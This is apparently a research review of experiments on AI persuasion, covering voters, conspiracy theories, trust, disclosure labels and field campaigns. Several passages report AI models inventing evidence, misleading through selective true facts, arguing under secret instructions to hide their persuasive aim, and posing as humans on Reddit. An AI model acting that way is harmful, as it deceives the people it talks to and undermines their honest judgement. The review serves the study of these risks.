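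Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large as in the United States. Preventing the chatbot from using facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. The American effect may have been smaller because most voters had already firmly made up their minds about Donald Trump.

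### Arguing for false conspiracy theories

These results are reassuring only if facts persuade people because they are true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the first three experiments.

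| Chatbot | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. Its ordinary safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant began 49% sure that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and was 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the participant's certainty fell to 10%.

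How strong participants found an argument had little to do with whether its evidence was real. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, but this did not hold across all four experiments.

The accuracy instruction cut the AI's ability to promote a theory by roughly two-thirds but did not detectably change its ability to debunk one. This was partly because the AI did not argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate information. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could still mislead by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out the context, which the researchers call paltering, so a listener who checked every claim might find nothing false and still be misled.

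The effects of newer models varied more. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when promoting a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and lowered belief by 14 points. Gemini was the most dishonest model but not the most persuasive. About 89% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, yet it moved people by 16 points and Claude by 23. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that lying is useless, but it fits the earlier finding that made-up information added nothing to persuasiveness.

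Arguing for the truth still had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking the theory reduced the share who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points, while no model increased that share by more than 9 points when promoting the theory. The researchers suspect that people are more careful about what they tell others because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

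Corrections also worked well, at least immediately. In the first experiment, they left people believing the theory slightly less than at the start. But participants gave their final rating right after the correction, so the experiment does not show whether the false evidence would influence them again once they had forgotten the correction.

### What listeners take on trust

Everyone in these experiments heard from an AI, but some trusted it more than others. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments in which 2,594 people had rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Each step up the scale was associated with about 2.1 points more belief change. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points. Costello and colleagues conclude that trust in AI may modestly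 help persuasion but is not necessary for it.

The second part of that conclusion holds for general trust in AI, but whether the help is modest depends on how widely people differ in that trust. If the relationship is linear, someone at the top of the trust scale would move almost 13 points more than someone at the bottom, which is more than the whole effect among people with low trust. In the conspiracy-promotion experiments, Costello and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. The researchers did not assign trust at random in either case, so the link may not be causal.

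Answers to a general question about AI are also weak evidence of whether people distrusted this particular chatbot. Someone can be wary of ChatGPT and still expect a chatbot in a research study to tell the truth. Participants had little reason to think it was lying or worked for someone they disliked. Experiments that change what people believe about the AI's identity or bias test the role of distrust more directly.

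Trust matters because people can hardly check dozens of claims during a conversation. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims, like accurate ones, left people feeling they had learned a lot.

Bayes' theorem puts a limit on how far unchecked facts should move anyone. Suppose a listener gives a chatbot the same 60% chance of honesty as the pipe salesperson, and expects it otherwise to produce an equally impressive list of facts whatever the truth. The listener would then hear such a list at least 40% of the time if the chatbot's conclusion were false, and at most 100% of the time if it were true, so the likelihood ratio cannot be higher than

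1 / 0.4 = 2.5,

however many facts the list contains. A listener who starts out 20% sure should end up no more than about 38% sure. If the listener thinks there is a 95% chance that the chatbot is honest, the highest possible ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, and they could reach 83%. Better arguments can bring a listener closer to the limit, but raising it takes more trust or a fact that the listener can check.

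The effects in these experiments are small enough to be compatible with participants trusting the AI a great deal or only a little. GPT-4o without safeguards raised average belief in a conspiracy theory from 55 to about 69. If the average is treated as one person's belief, that shift corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.8. In principle, even someone who thought the chatbot was slightly more likely than not to be making things up could reasonably have moved that far. It is still unclear how well the same facts would work from a speaker whom the audience actively distrusts.

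Tadepalli's objection that participants have volunteered to listen applies here too. In the *Science* experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their payment, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations must have held some interest. Still, no one else was there to argue against the chatbot.

The human persuaders were also at a disadvantage because they were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion by text happens between friends, or between doctors and their patients. An AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater people have never met might not be more persuasive than their own doctor.

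## What changes when people see the AI differently

Doubts about a chatbot's politics make it less persuasive. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that academic economists mostly reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

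Four groups of people differed in what they read beforehand. The control group read nothing about the AI. A second group read a general caution that AI systems can be biased and are not definitive sources. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. The stronger version of this warning added a photo of Sam Altman with a politician from the opposing party and details of his donations to that party's side.

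On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the heavier one. The heavier warning therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had firmly held the belief, 22.1% gave it up completely after the heavier warning, compared with 34.4% in the control group.

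The general caution made almost no difference, though it also reassured people that AI companies try to reduce bias. People seem to have cared less about whether the AI might be wrong than about whose side it was on, as you would expect from Benquo's remark on LessWrong.

Based on the transcripts, the heavier warning seems to have worked by getting people to dispute more of what ChatGPT told them. To measure this, the researchers had a second language model compare pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the person argued more, then combined about 60 comparisons per transcript into a score. People who had read the heavier warning also wrote more. They did not seem to disengage or dismiss ChatGPT's points, although dismissiveness was harder to measure.

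However, everyone in the study had to finish the conversation, whereas a suspicious user outside the study can leave. The heavier warning also made people 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions in future. Attacking an AI's neutrality might therefore reduce how many people use it this way, as well as its effect on those who do.

### What the remaining 72% means

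A 28% loss leaves 72% of the effect, or between 60% and 84% given the confidence interval. The 72% would be the share of persuasion produced by arguments, and the rest the share produced by trust, only if the warning had removed all trust in ChatGPT and done nothing else.

The warning almost certainly left a lot of trust in place. Participants read that the model might "inadvertently" reflect the other side's views, a mild accusation. Nobody told them that the model lied or invented figures. After the conversation, their general trust in AI chatbots was only 0.10 standard deviations lower than the control group's.

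The result cannot reveal the total contribution of trust, because two very different hypothetical cases would both produce the 28% reduction in persuasion that DiGiuseppe and Robison found. In the first, persuasion is proportional to trust, so someone with no trust in the chatbot would not be persuaded at all. A warning that removes 28% of people's trust then removes 28% of the effect, even though all of the effect depended on trust. In the second, the facts alone produce 72% of the effect whoever supplies them, and the warning destroys all trust, which removes the other 28%.

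Researchers could separate the influence of trust from that of argument quality by testing increasingly damaging warnings about the chatbot and seeing whether its persuasive effect falls towards zero or levels off. The two partisan warnings, which reduced the effect by 23% and 28%, are too similar to show this. News that the chatbot had fabricated its statistics might reduce the effect far more.

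Even the 28% may not be due entirely to lost trust. The warning also reminded people of the contest between the parties, which could make them defend their views harder against any speaker.

Another problem affects the percentage but not the gap between the groups. People qualified for the study by agreeing at least moderately with a mistaken belief, and some of them would have given a lower answer the second time even without the conversation. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so it couldn't measure this drop. If the drop accounted for, say, 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the conversation's effect was 1.0 point and the heavier warning removed 34% of it.

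### Revealing the chatbot's purpose

Telling people about a chatbot's instructions reduced its persuasive effect by about half. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that presented itself as part of a campaign's outreach. The policies and the instruction to persuade with facts and evidence came from the *Science* experiments.

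One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a permanent banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same AI label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot had no information about which group it was talking to.

| What people saw | Shift towards the policy, in attitude points | Share who openly disagreed in the chat |
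|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, the extra information reduced the chatbot's influence by an estimated 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Only 79% of recipients remembered the information. Among those who did, the estimated reduction was 8.6 points.

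The AI label had little chance to make a difference because 98% of people who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of them mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

People who knew the chatbot's purpose wrote slightly more messages than the control group and reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments. As with the warning about political bias, knowing this did not make people leave early.

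People who know a chatbot was ordered to support a policy have good reason to discount what it said. It would support the policy whatever the evidence, like a newspaper that always endorses the same party, so by Bayes' theorem its choice of side is not evidence for the policy. Its facts may also be one-sided. An automated fact-checker rated about 96% of this chatbot's claims as accurate, but that rating doesn't cover what the chatbot left out.

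### Why the conspiracy study found something different

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found no detectable drop in the AI's effect when they announced its aim or presented the conversation as a debate. According to Nautilus, the researchers had expected these framings to dispel the idea that the AI was unbiased.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Halving the standard effect in the conspiracy experiment would have reduced it by about 5.5 points, slightly less than the experiment could reliably detect.

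The British participants also learned that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim, which is a reason to suspect bad faith. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all the information as one package, so the order to conceal may have done more damage than the intention to persuade. In the conspiracy study, the researchers told people only what the AI would try to do.

The announcement may have told people discussing conspiracy theories little they could not have worked out, since an immediate rebuttal shows that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. But the British participants were also suspicious. Even without a label, they scored an average of 4.6 out of 7 for awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and full disclosure raised this only to about 5.2.

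The subject matter may be more important. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so a speaker determined to refute them could still give a fair picture of the evidence. Most policies have both advantages and drawbacks, so an advocate who mentions only the advantages leaves out much of what a listener needs to know. Knowing that the speaker is an advocate should therefore matter more when the subject is a policy. Testing the same disclosure on both subjects would show whether it does.

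### Human or machine

Political bias and hidden instructions are reasons to doubt a speaker's motives. Knowing only that the speaker is a machine has less consistent effects.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and others were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Those labelled as AI-written raised it by 1.0 point less than those labelled as human-written, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.9 to +0.8).

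This result is fairly strong because the researchers chose topics on which few people had firm views, where sources usually matter most. However, both labels named an expert, so the experiment compared two credible sources. Among people who believed the label they saw, the human expert's advantage was slightly larger, at 1.8 points, and close to statistical significance. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI persuasion could be self-limiting if people learned to dismiss arguments they recognize as machine-made, but they consider the evidence for this weak so far.

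Results from conversations are less consistent. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told people they were talking either to an AI or to a human expert. An AI wrote the replies in both cases and reduced mistaken beliefs by similar amounts. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that only 45% of those told they were talking to an expert described the speaker as human, but that the result also held among people who did.

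A later experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), used the same basic design with people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Their belief fell by about 7 points when they thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They also rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this difference in ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion.

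Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI on health than on other subjects, and may have grown warier in general since the earlier study. But they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, with no equivalent exclusion in the AI group. If these people were harder to persuade, leaving them out made the human label look more effective. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, adding them to the roughly 180 people who remained in the human group would have lowered its average from 13 points to about 9, and most of the gap would disappear.

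People can also be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI again wrote every reply and argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to another participant.

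The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed or not a real opinion, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it. This would make an AI persuasive for a reason unrelated to its credibility or its arguments. The effect may require low stakes, though, because few people have much to lose by conceding a point about exercise, while someone whose view of vaccines is challenged has more reason to resist.

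In these experiments, how much people argued often changed with how they saw the AI. Warnings of political bias and disclosure of the chatbot's instructions produced more arguing and less persuasion, while Tomaino found less arguing and more persuasion. This fits Sternthal and colleagues' idea that the source affects how many arguments listeners come up with themselves.

It is still unclear whether arguing protects people from persuasion. Those who remain unconvinced have more to argue about, so arguing may result from failed persuasion rather than cause it. No one in these experiments was randomly assigned to argue or stay quiet. In *Just the Facts*, where some people did have to debate the AI, it persuaded them about as well as it persuaded everyone else.

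An AI's track record may influence people more than the fact that it is an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people completed several introductory trials with an adviser. Helpful advice in these trials made AI advisers, but not human advisers, more persuasive later.

### When AI works behind a human name

Much AI-written text reaches people under a human name. In Karabelnicoff and Madsen's workplace email experiment, the label "Edited by ChatGPT" reduced persuasiveness about a third as much as an unreliable sender did. Strong arguments also gained more persuasiveness from a reliable sender than weak ones did, which is reasonable when readers have to take the evidence on trust.

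The label may have mattered here because it revealed something new about a person. Chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI, but someone who asks a colleague for advice may be disappointed to learn that AI helped write the answer. In the labelled group, readers who viewed AI more favourably found the emails more persuasive.

Undisclosed AI help can make the sender more credible. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected paragraphs that British adults had written about political proposals, and AI-written versions that the same people could edit, for *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Readers who didn't know about the AI thought the writers of the AI versions were better educated and more confident.

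Readers' choices with money also matched this impression. In one test, 802 readers each had 20 pence and could give any part of it to a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times that amount and choose how much to return. Readers gave 1.6 pence more to writers whose paragraphs came from an AI. In a separate test with 7,996 readers, the AI paragraphs were 1.4 points more persuasive.

Both advantages were largest where the AI version most changed readers' impression of the writer. Where it changed that impression little, it was no more persuasive than the original. This fits the idea that good writing persuades partly by making its author seem credible. But the AI version changed impressions most when the original paragraph was weak, so its better reasons could explain both the trust and the persuasion.

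The finding complicates any comparison between a famous source and an anonymous one, because readers of a fluent, well-informed post may imagine a competent author even if the account has no reputation.

### The missing experiment

These studies compare an AI with a human, or an ordinary AI with one that people have reason to suspect. None compares an AI's words under its own name with the same words under a trusted institution's name. Favero and colleagues did vary the names of public health agencies, but on hand-washing advice that nearly everyone had already heard.

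To test the credibility position directly, researchers could have an AI write one text about an unfamiliar question, such as how dangerous a newly discovered infection is. They would attribute it at random to a health agency, a newspaper, a named AI such as ChatGPT, or an unknown account. Because the text would be identical, any difference in belief would come from the attribution. Each group should include people who distrust the named source, since an average could hide opposite reactions.

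Adding a second version of the text with weaker reasons would let researchers compare the effects of source and argument. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 500 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, which suggests about 4,000 participants for the eight groups made by four sources and two versions. Testing whether a trusted name makes people less sensitive to weak reasons would take about twice as many, because researchers would be comparing two differences, each with its own sampling error.

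The answer would still depend on the materials. So to compare the two effects in general, researchers would need several texts and several sources of each kind, chosen to resemble what people encounter.

Researchers would also have to question participants again some weeks later, with and without a reminder of the source, because the advantage of a credible name can fade. Paying everyone to read to the end would hide one of the name's main benefits, which is that it gets more people to read the text. If the agency and the newspaper agreed to take part, researchers could send the text as a real message under each name and count how many people opened it.

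## Why laboratory persuasion has not shown up at scale

Outside paid experiments, a campaign or company has to reach people and hold their attention before any argument can work. The average shift across a target audience is roughly

average shift = share reached × share of those who pay attention × average effect on those who do.

This is the earlier formula for total influence, divided by the size of the audience. Because the terms multiply, the result is small if any one of them is very low.

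### Text-message chatbots in the midterms

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used chatbots to text voters. Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes one service, Convos, which trains an AI agent on material the campaign supplies, such as the candidate's biography, policies and events. The agent sends voters a "starter text", and anyone who replies can chat with it. This resembles the laboratory set-up, except that the voters have not agreed to take part.

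Few voters have replied to AI-powered campaign texts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) covers a campaign in which, according to Tadepalli, 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, the group Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. A vendor quoted in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. The vendor also claimed that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures could be right if many people received several texts.

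The table applies the formula to the campaign with the 1.7% response rate, assuming that every text arrived. The effects on people who paid attention come from laboratory studies. An effect of 10 attitude points is typical of conversations about policy, and 2.5 points is close to the effect of chatbots promoting a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election.

| Who paid attention | Assumed effect on them | Average shift across all targeted voters |
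|---|---|---|
| Everyone who replied (1.7%) | 10 points | 0.17 points |
| Everyone who replied (1.7%) | 2.5 points | 0.04 points |
| Those who stayed for an hour (about 0.2% to 0.3%) | 10 points | 0.02 to 0.03 points |
| Those who stayed for an hour (about 0.2% to 0.3%) | 2.5 points | Less than 0.01 points |

These estimates could be too low, because some people who didn't reply must have read the starter text. If it moved each of them by 0.1 points, another invented figure, the text would add more than half the effect of all the conversations in the top row. The estimates could also be too high, because people who answer a candidate's text may already support that candidate, and because the effects of conversations fade. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

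Low attention also limits what a much better persuader could do. Even an AI that moved everyone who replied by the full 100 points would shift the targeted voters by only 1.7 points on average through its conversations.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The users of a popular chatbot come to it on their own, so the company that runs it doesn't have to text strangers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether such a company could quietly change its users' opinions. They built a chatbot with most of ChatGPT's features and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get familiar with it.

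The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to different versions for eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

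Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects equal about 1 and 12 points on a 0-to-100 attitude scale. In estimates of how people would vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion changed support by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to +3.7) and the open conversation changed it by 21.

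Differences in audience or topic cannot explain the tenfold gap, because both effects come from the same pool of voters and the same topic. Low exposure explains part of it. About 40% of people with the stealth version never had a conversation in which UBI came up, even though the researchers had chosen a topic connected to jobs and money and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered UBI, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested economic topics to everyone's version.

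The formula can be run backwards to correct for this. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions changed attitudes only through those conversations, the effect on people who heard the argument was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues report 0.068, so low exposure accounts for a factor of about two. The open conversation was still about five times as persuasive.

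Much of the remaining gap probably reflects how briefly the stealth chatbot argued. Its sentences mentioning UBI totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Someone asking for help with a household budget also has little reason to think hard about a passing remark on UBI. The familiar chatbot could persuade people when the conversation was about the topic it was promoting. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to present it favourably. These conversations shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

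Timing also contributed, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a stealth remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This estimate is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomize who had a recent opening.

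It is less clear whether more frequent remarks would have helped. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for UBI heard the argument 2.4 times as often as people with few openings, but were not detectably more persuaded. But the effects were so small that the test could easily have missed a proportional increase. The weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect built up.

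The experiment offers little support for the credibility position. The effect was larger among people who already trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. An unfamiliar chatbot that argued its case properly was far more persuasive than a familiar one that only hinted at its view. However, participants had only four weeks to come to rely on the chatbot, and they knew that the study might expose them to persuasion. The chatbot also volunteered its opinions on UBI, whereas the politician in the forum story relied on an assistant for information about the matter being decided.

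A company that wanted a larger effect could argue more often or more forcefully, but it might lose users. Even with the restrained version, people rated the platform as slightly more biased and were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it, though they did not use it less during the study. Campaigns face a similar trade-off. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in both Britain and the United States found openly persuasive AI outreach less acceptable, and it made British participants less willing to take part. The estimated effect on Americans' willingness was similar but not statistically significant.

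A one-point shift in attitudes can still matter if it applies to enough people. Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Changing the instructions of a chatbot with a hundred million users would cost almost nothing.

### Hostile conditions

In laboratory studies, an AI already has people's attention. Tadepalli points out that it can also write long, coherent paragraphs to people who probably don't hold their beliefs very firmly, while a real canvasser first has to keep people from shutting the door. Simon thinks that shifting an existing view is even harder than getting attention. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who worked on the chatbot election experiments, stresses that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it.

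The point about weakly held beliefs has the least support. Stealth persuasion worked about as well on people with strong views of UBI as on people with mild ones, and chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories among people who were fairly sure of them. Firm beliefs may matter more in elections, where voters are often attached to a party.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently limited influence in the world than to experiments. This estimate is compatible with AI beating champion debaters, because Linch's definition of persuasion also includes winning attention, building relationships and spreading new ideologies.

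Linch also describes a case where AI did persuade people outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The same model, GPT-4o, reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written for the same kind of discussion.

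Unlike the models in OpenAI's test, the Reddit accounts could lie about who they were. They posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, so part of their success may have come from false credibility. They also had an audience that had asked for counterarguments. The case is therefore an exception that fits the reach position, because AI persuaded people outside the laboratory in a place where it did not have to win their attention.

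### Advertisements and election results

Campaigns also spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times what they spent in the 2024 election cycle, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Republicans then lost badly. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, was one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

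Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the polls would have missed some of the change, and Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

That result counts against the idea that AI-generated ads could swing a national election by many points, but it doesn't show whether they had a small effect or none. Total advertising spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-generated ads made up roughly 3% of it. Coppock and colleagues found that seeing a campaign advertisement in 2016 changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point. Even if AI-generated ads worked twice as well, their effect would be too small to detect given a four-point polling error.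 Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them.

If the ads failed, they failed for a different reason than the chatbots did. Campaigns can pay to show AI-made ads to a large audience, but the ads can't answer viewers' objections. The text-message chatbots could, but hardly anyone talked with them.

### Influence operations and anonymous accounts

Governments that run covert propaganda have a motive to use persuasive AI and few scruples about how they use it. OpenAI publishes reports on operations that it catches using its models, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report, from 2024, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

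The operations in that report used older models, and OpenAI could have missed one that reached a large audience. But a successful operation has to become popular, which makes it harder to hide, so the lack of known successes is still some evidence that they are rare.

Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. No one appears to have measured their effect. Accounts like these lack both followers and a reputation, so their failure would fit both the reach position and the credibility position.

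### What a persuaded voter costs

If attention is the bottleneck, AI should cut the cost of persuading voters by much less than it cuts the cost of writing messages. Simon reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. With $1 million, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI instead of 10,000. That saving is useful, but AI can write the messages almost for free, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably the cost of getting someone to listen.

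The estimate may already be out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, which earlier research had not found. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If a newer model persuades twice as many of the people it talks to, the cost per persuaded voter falls by half. But these were survey experiments, so they do not show whether more people would choose to talk to a more persuasive model.

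### Could better deployment close the gap?

The poor results so far may partly reflect inexperience. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in advertisements and have a lot left to try. The chatbots were also new, and an unexpected text from a political campaign is a poor way to start a conversation. If a campaign doubled its response rate, it would double its total effect even if its arguments stayed the same.

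Small effects could also be real and go unnoticed. A simple experiment would need about a million voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 percentage points in a campaign's share of the vote. In a race with a million votes, that shift would change the margin by 4,000 votes, which is sometimes enough to change the winner. Tadepalli's evidence is therefore much better at ruling out a revolution in campaigning than at showing that AI makes no difference.

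This reply is a poor defense of the strongest fears about AI persuasion, because an effect too small to see in election results is also too small to count as superpersuasion at scale. Anyone defending those fears has to argue that a better way of deploying AI would have a much larger effect, and explain where the extra attention would come from.

Voters may seek advice from AI themselves, without a campaign having to win their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a woman in Los Angeles who asked Claude for help with her ballot. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. But such requests are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data from the last week of September 2026, in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a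 voting recommendation.

### Whether trust supplies the attention

The gap between laboratory and field results directly supports the reach position, because conversations with AI change minds when people take part in them, but most people don't. The argument position can still explain what happens within a conversation, since the open conversation about UBI changed as many people's views as we would expect from the laboratory studies.

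This evidence supports the credibility position only if trust determines whether a message is delivered and read. That is plausible, but none of the evidence tests it. Voters who ignored a campaign's chatbot may have distrusted it, or they may have been busy, bored by politics or tired of campaign texts.

A campaign could test whether trust in the sender affects response rates by sending the same opening text message from different senders, such as an unknown number, the candidate, and a union or church the voter belongs to. If the response rate rose from 1.7% to 17% when the text came from the voter's own union, trust would have multiplied the number of conversations by ten, even if it made none of the arguments more convincing. If the rate stayed near 2% whoever sent the text, the low response would be due to the medium or the subject.

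## Posing as a trusted source, or passing through one

If a trusted name helps a message get read and believed, AI-generated content can benefit from the name without earning that trust. It can pose as coming from a trusted source, as when a forged video carries a broadcaster's logo. It can also pass through a trusted source, as when a newspaper prints an article that a chatbot wrote. Only posing requires someone to deceive the audience, because in the second case the newspaper really did publish the article, and everyone involved may believe it is accurate.

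Either way, the text has to get past some check and then survive in public. The table describes four common forms.

| | What goes in | The check it gets past | What the audience sees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged news video | Real footage with a cloned voice or a copied logo | A platform's moderation | A familiar broadcaster, or a professor | Hardly anyone watches, or the broadcaster disowns it |
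| Invented expert | A made-up profile and ready-made quotations | A journalist in a hurry | An expert quoted in a newspaper | Someone tries to find the expert |
| AI-written article | A draft from a reporter or guest writer | An editor | The newspaper's name and a human byline | Someone spots an invented fact |
| Fabricated reference | A citation that a chatbot made up | The organization's own review | An official report with footnotes | Someone looks up the source |

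### Forged broadcasters and professors

Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned propaganda campaign, specializes in posing as organizations that people trust. ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, reviewed 135 items that the campaign posted on X in the first three months of 2025 (*Stolen voices*, 2025). The items used the logos of 81 organizations or the voices of people who belonged to them. More than three-quarters of these organizations were media outlets, universities or law enforcement agencies.

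About 40% of the videos took real footage of an academic, reporter or police officer and added AI-generated audio in the person's voice. The campaign impersonated academics about four times as often as people from other sectors. ISD thinks this is because audiences respect professors as experts but rarely recognize them. A professor's title therefore gives the video authority, and viewers have no memory of the real voice to compare with the fake.

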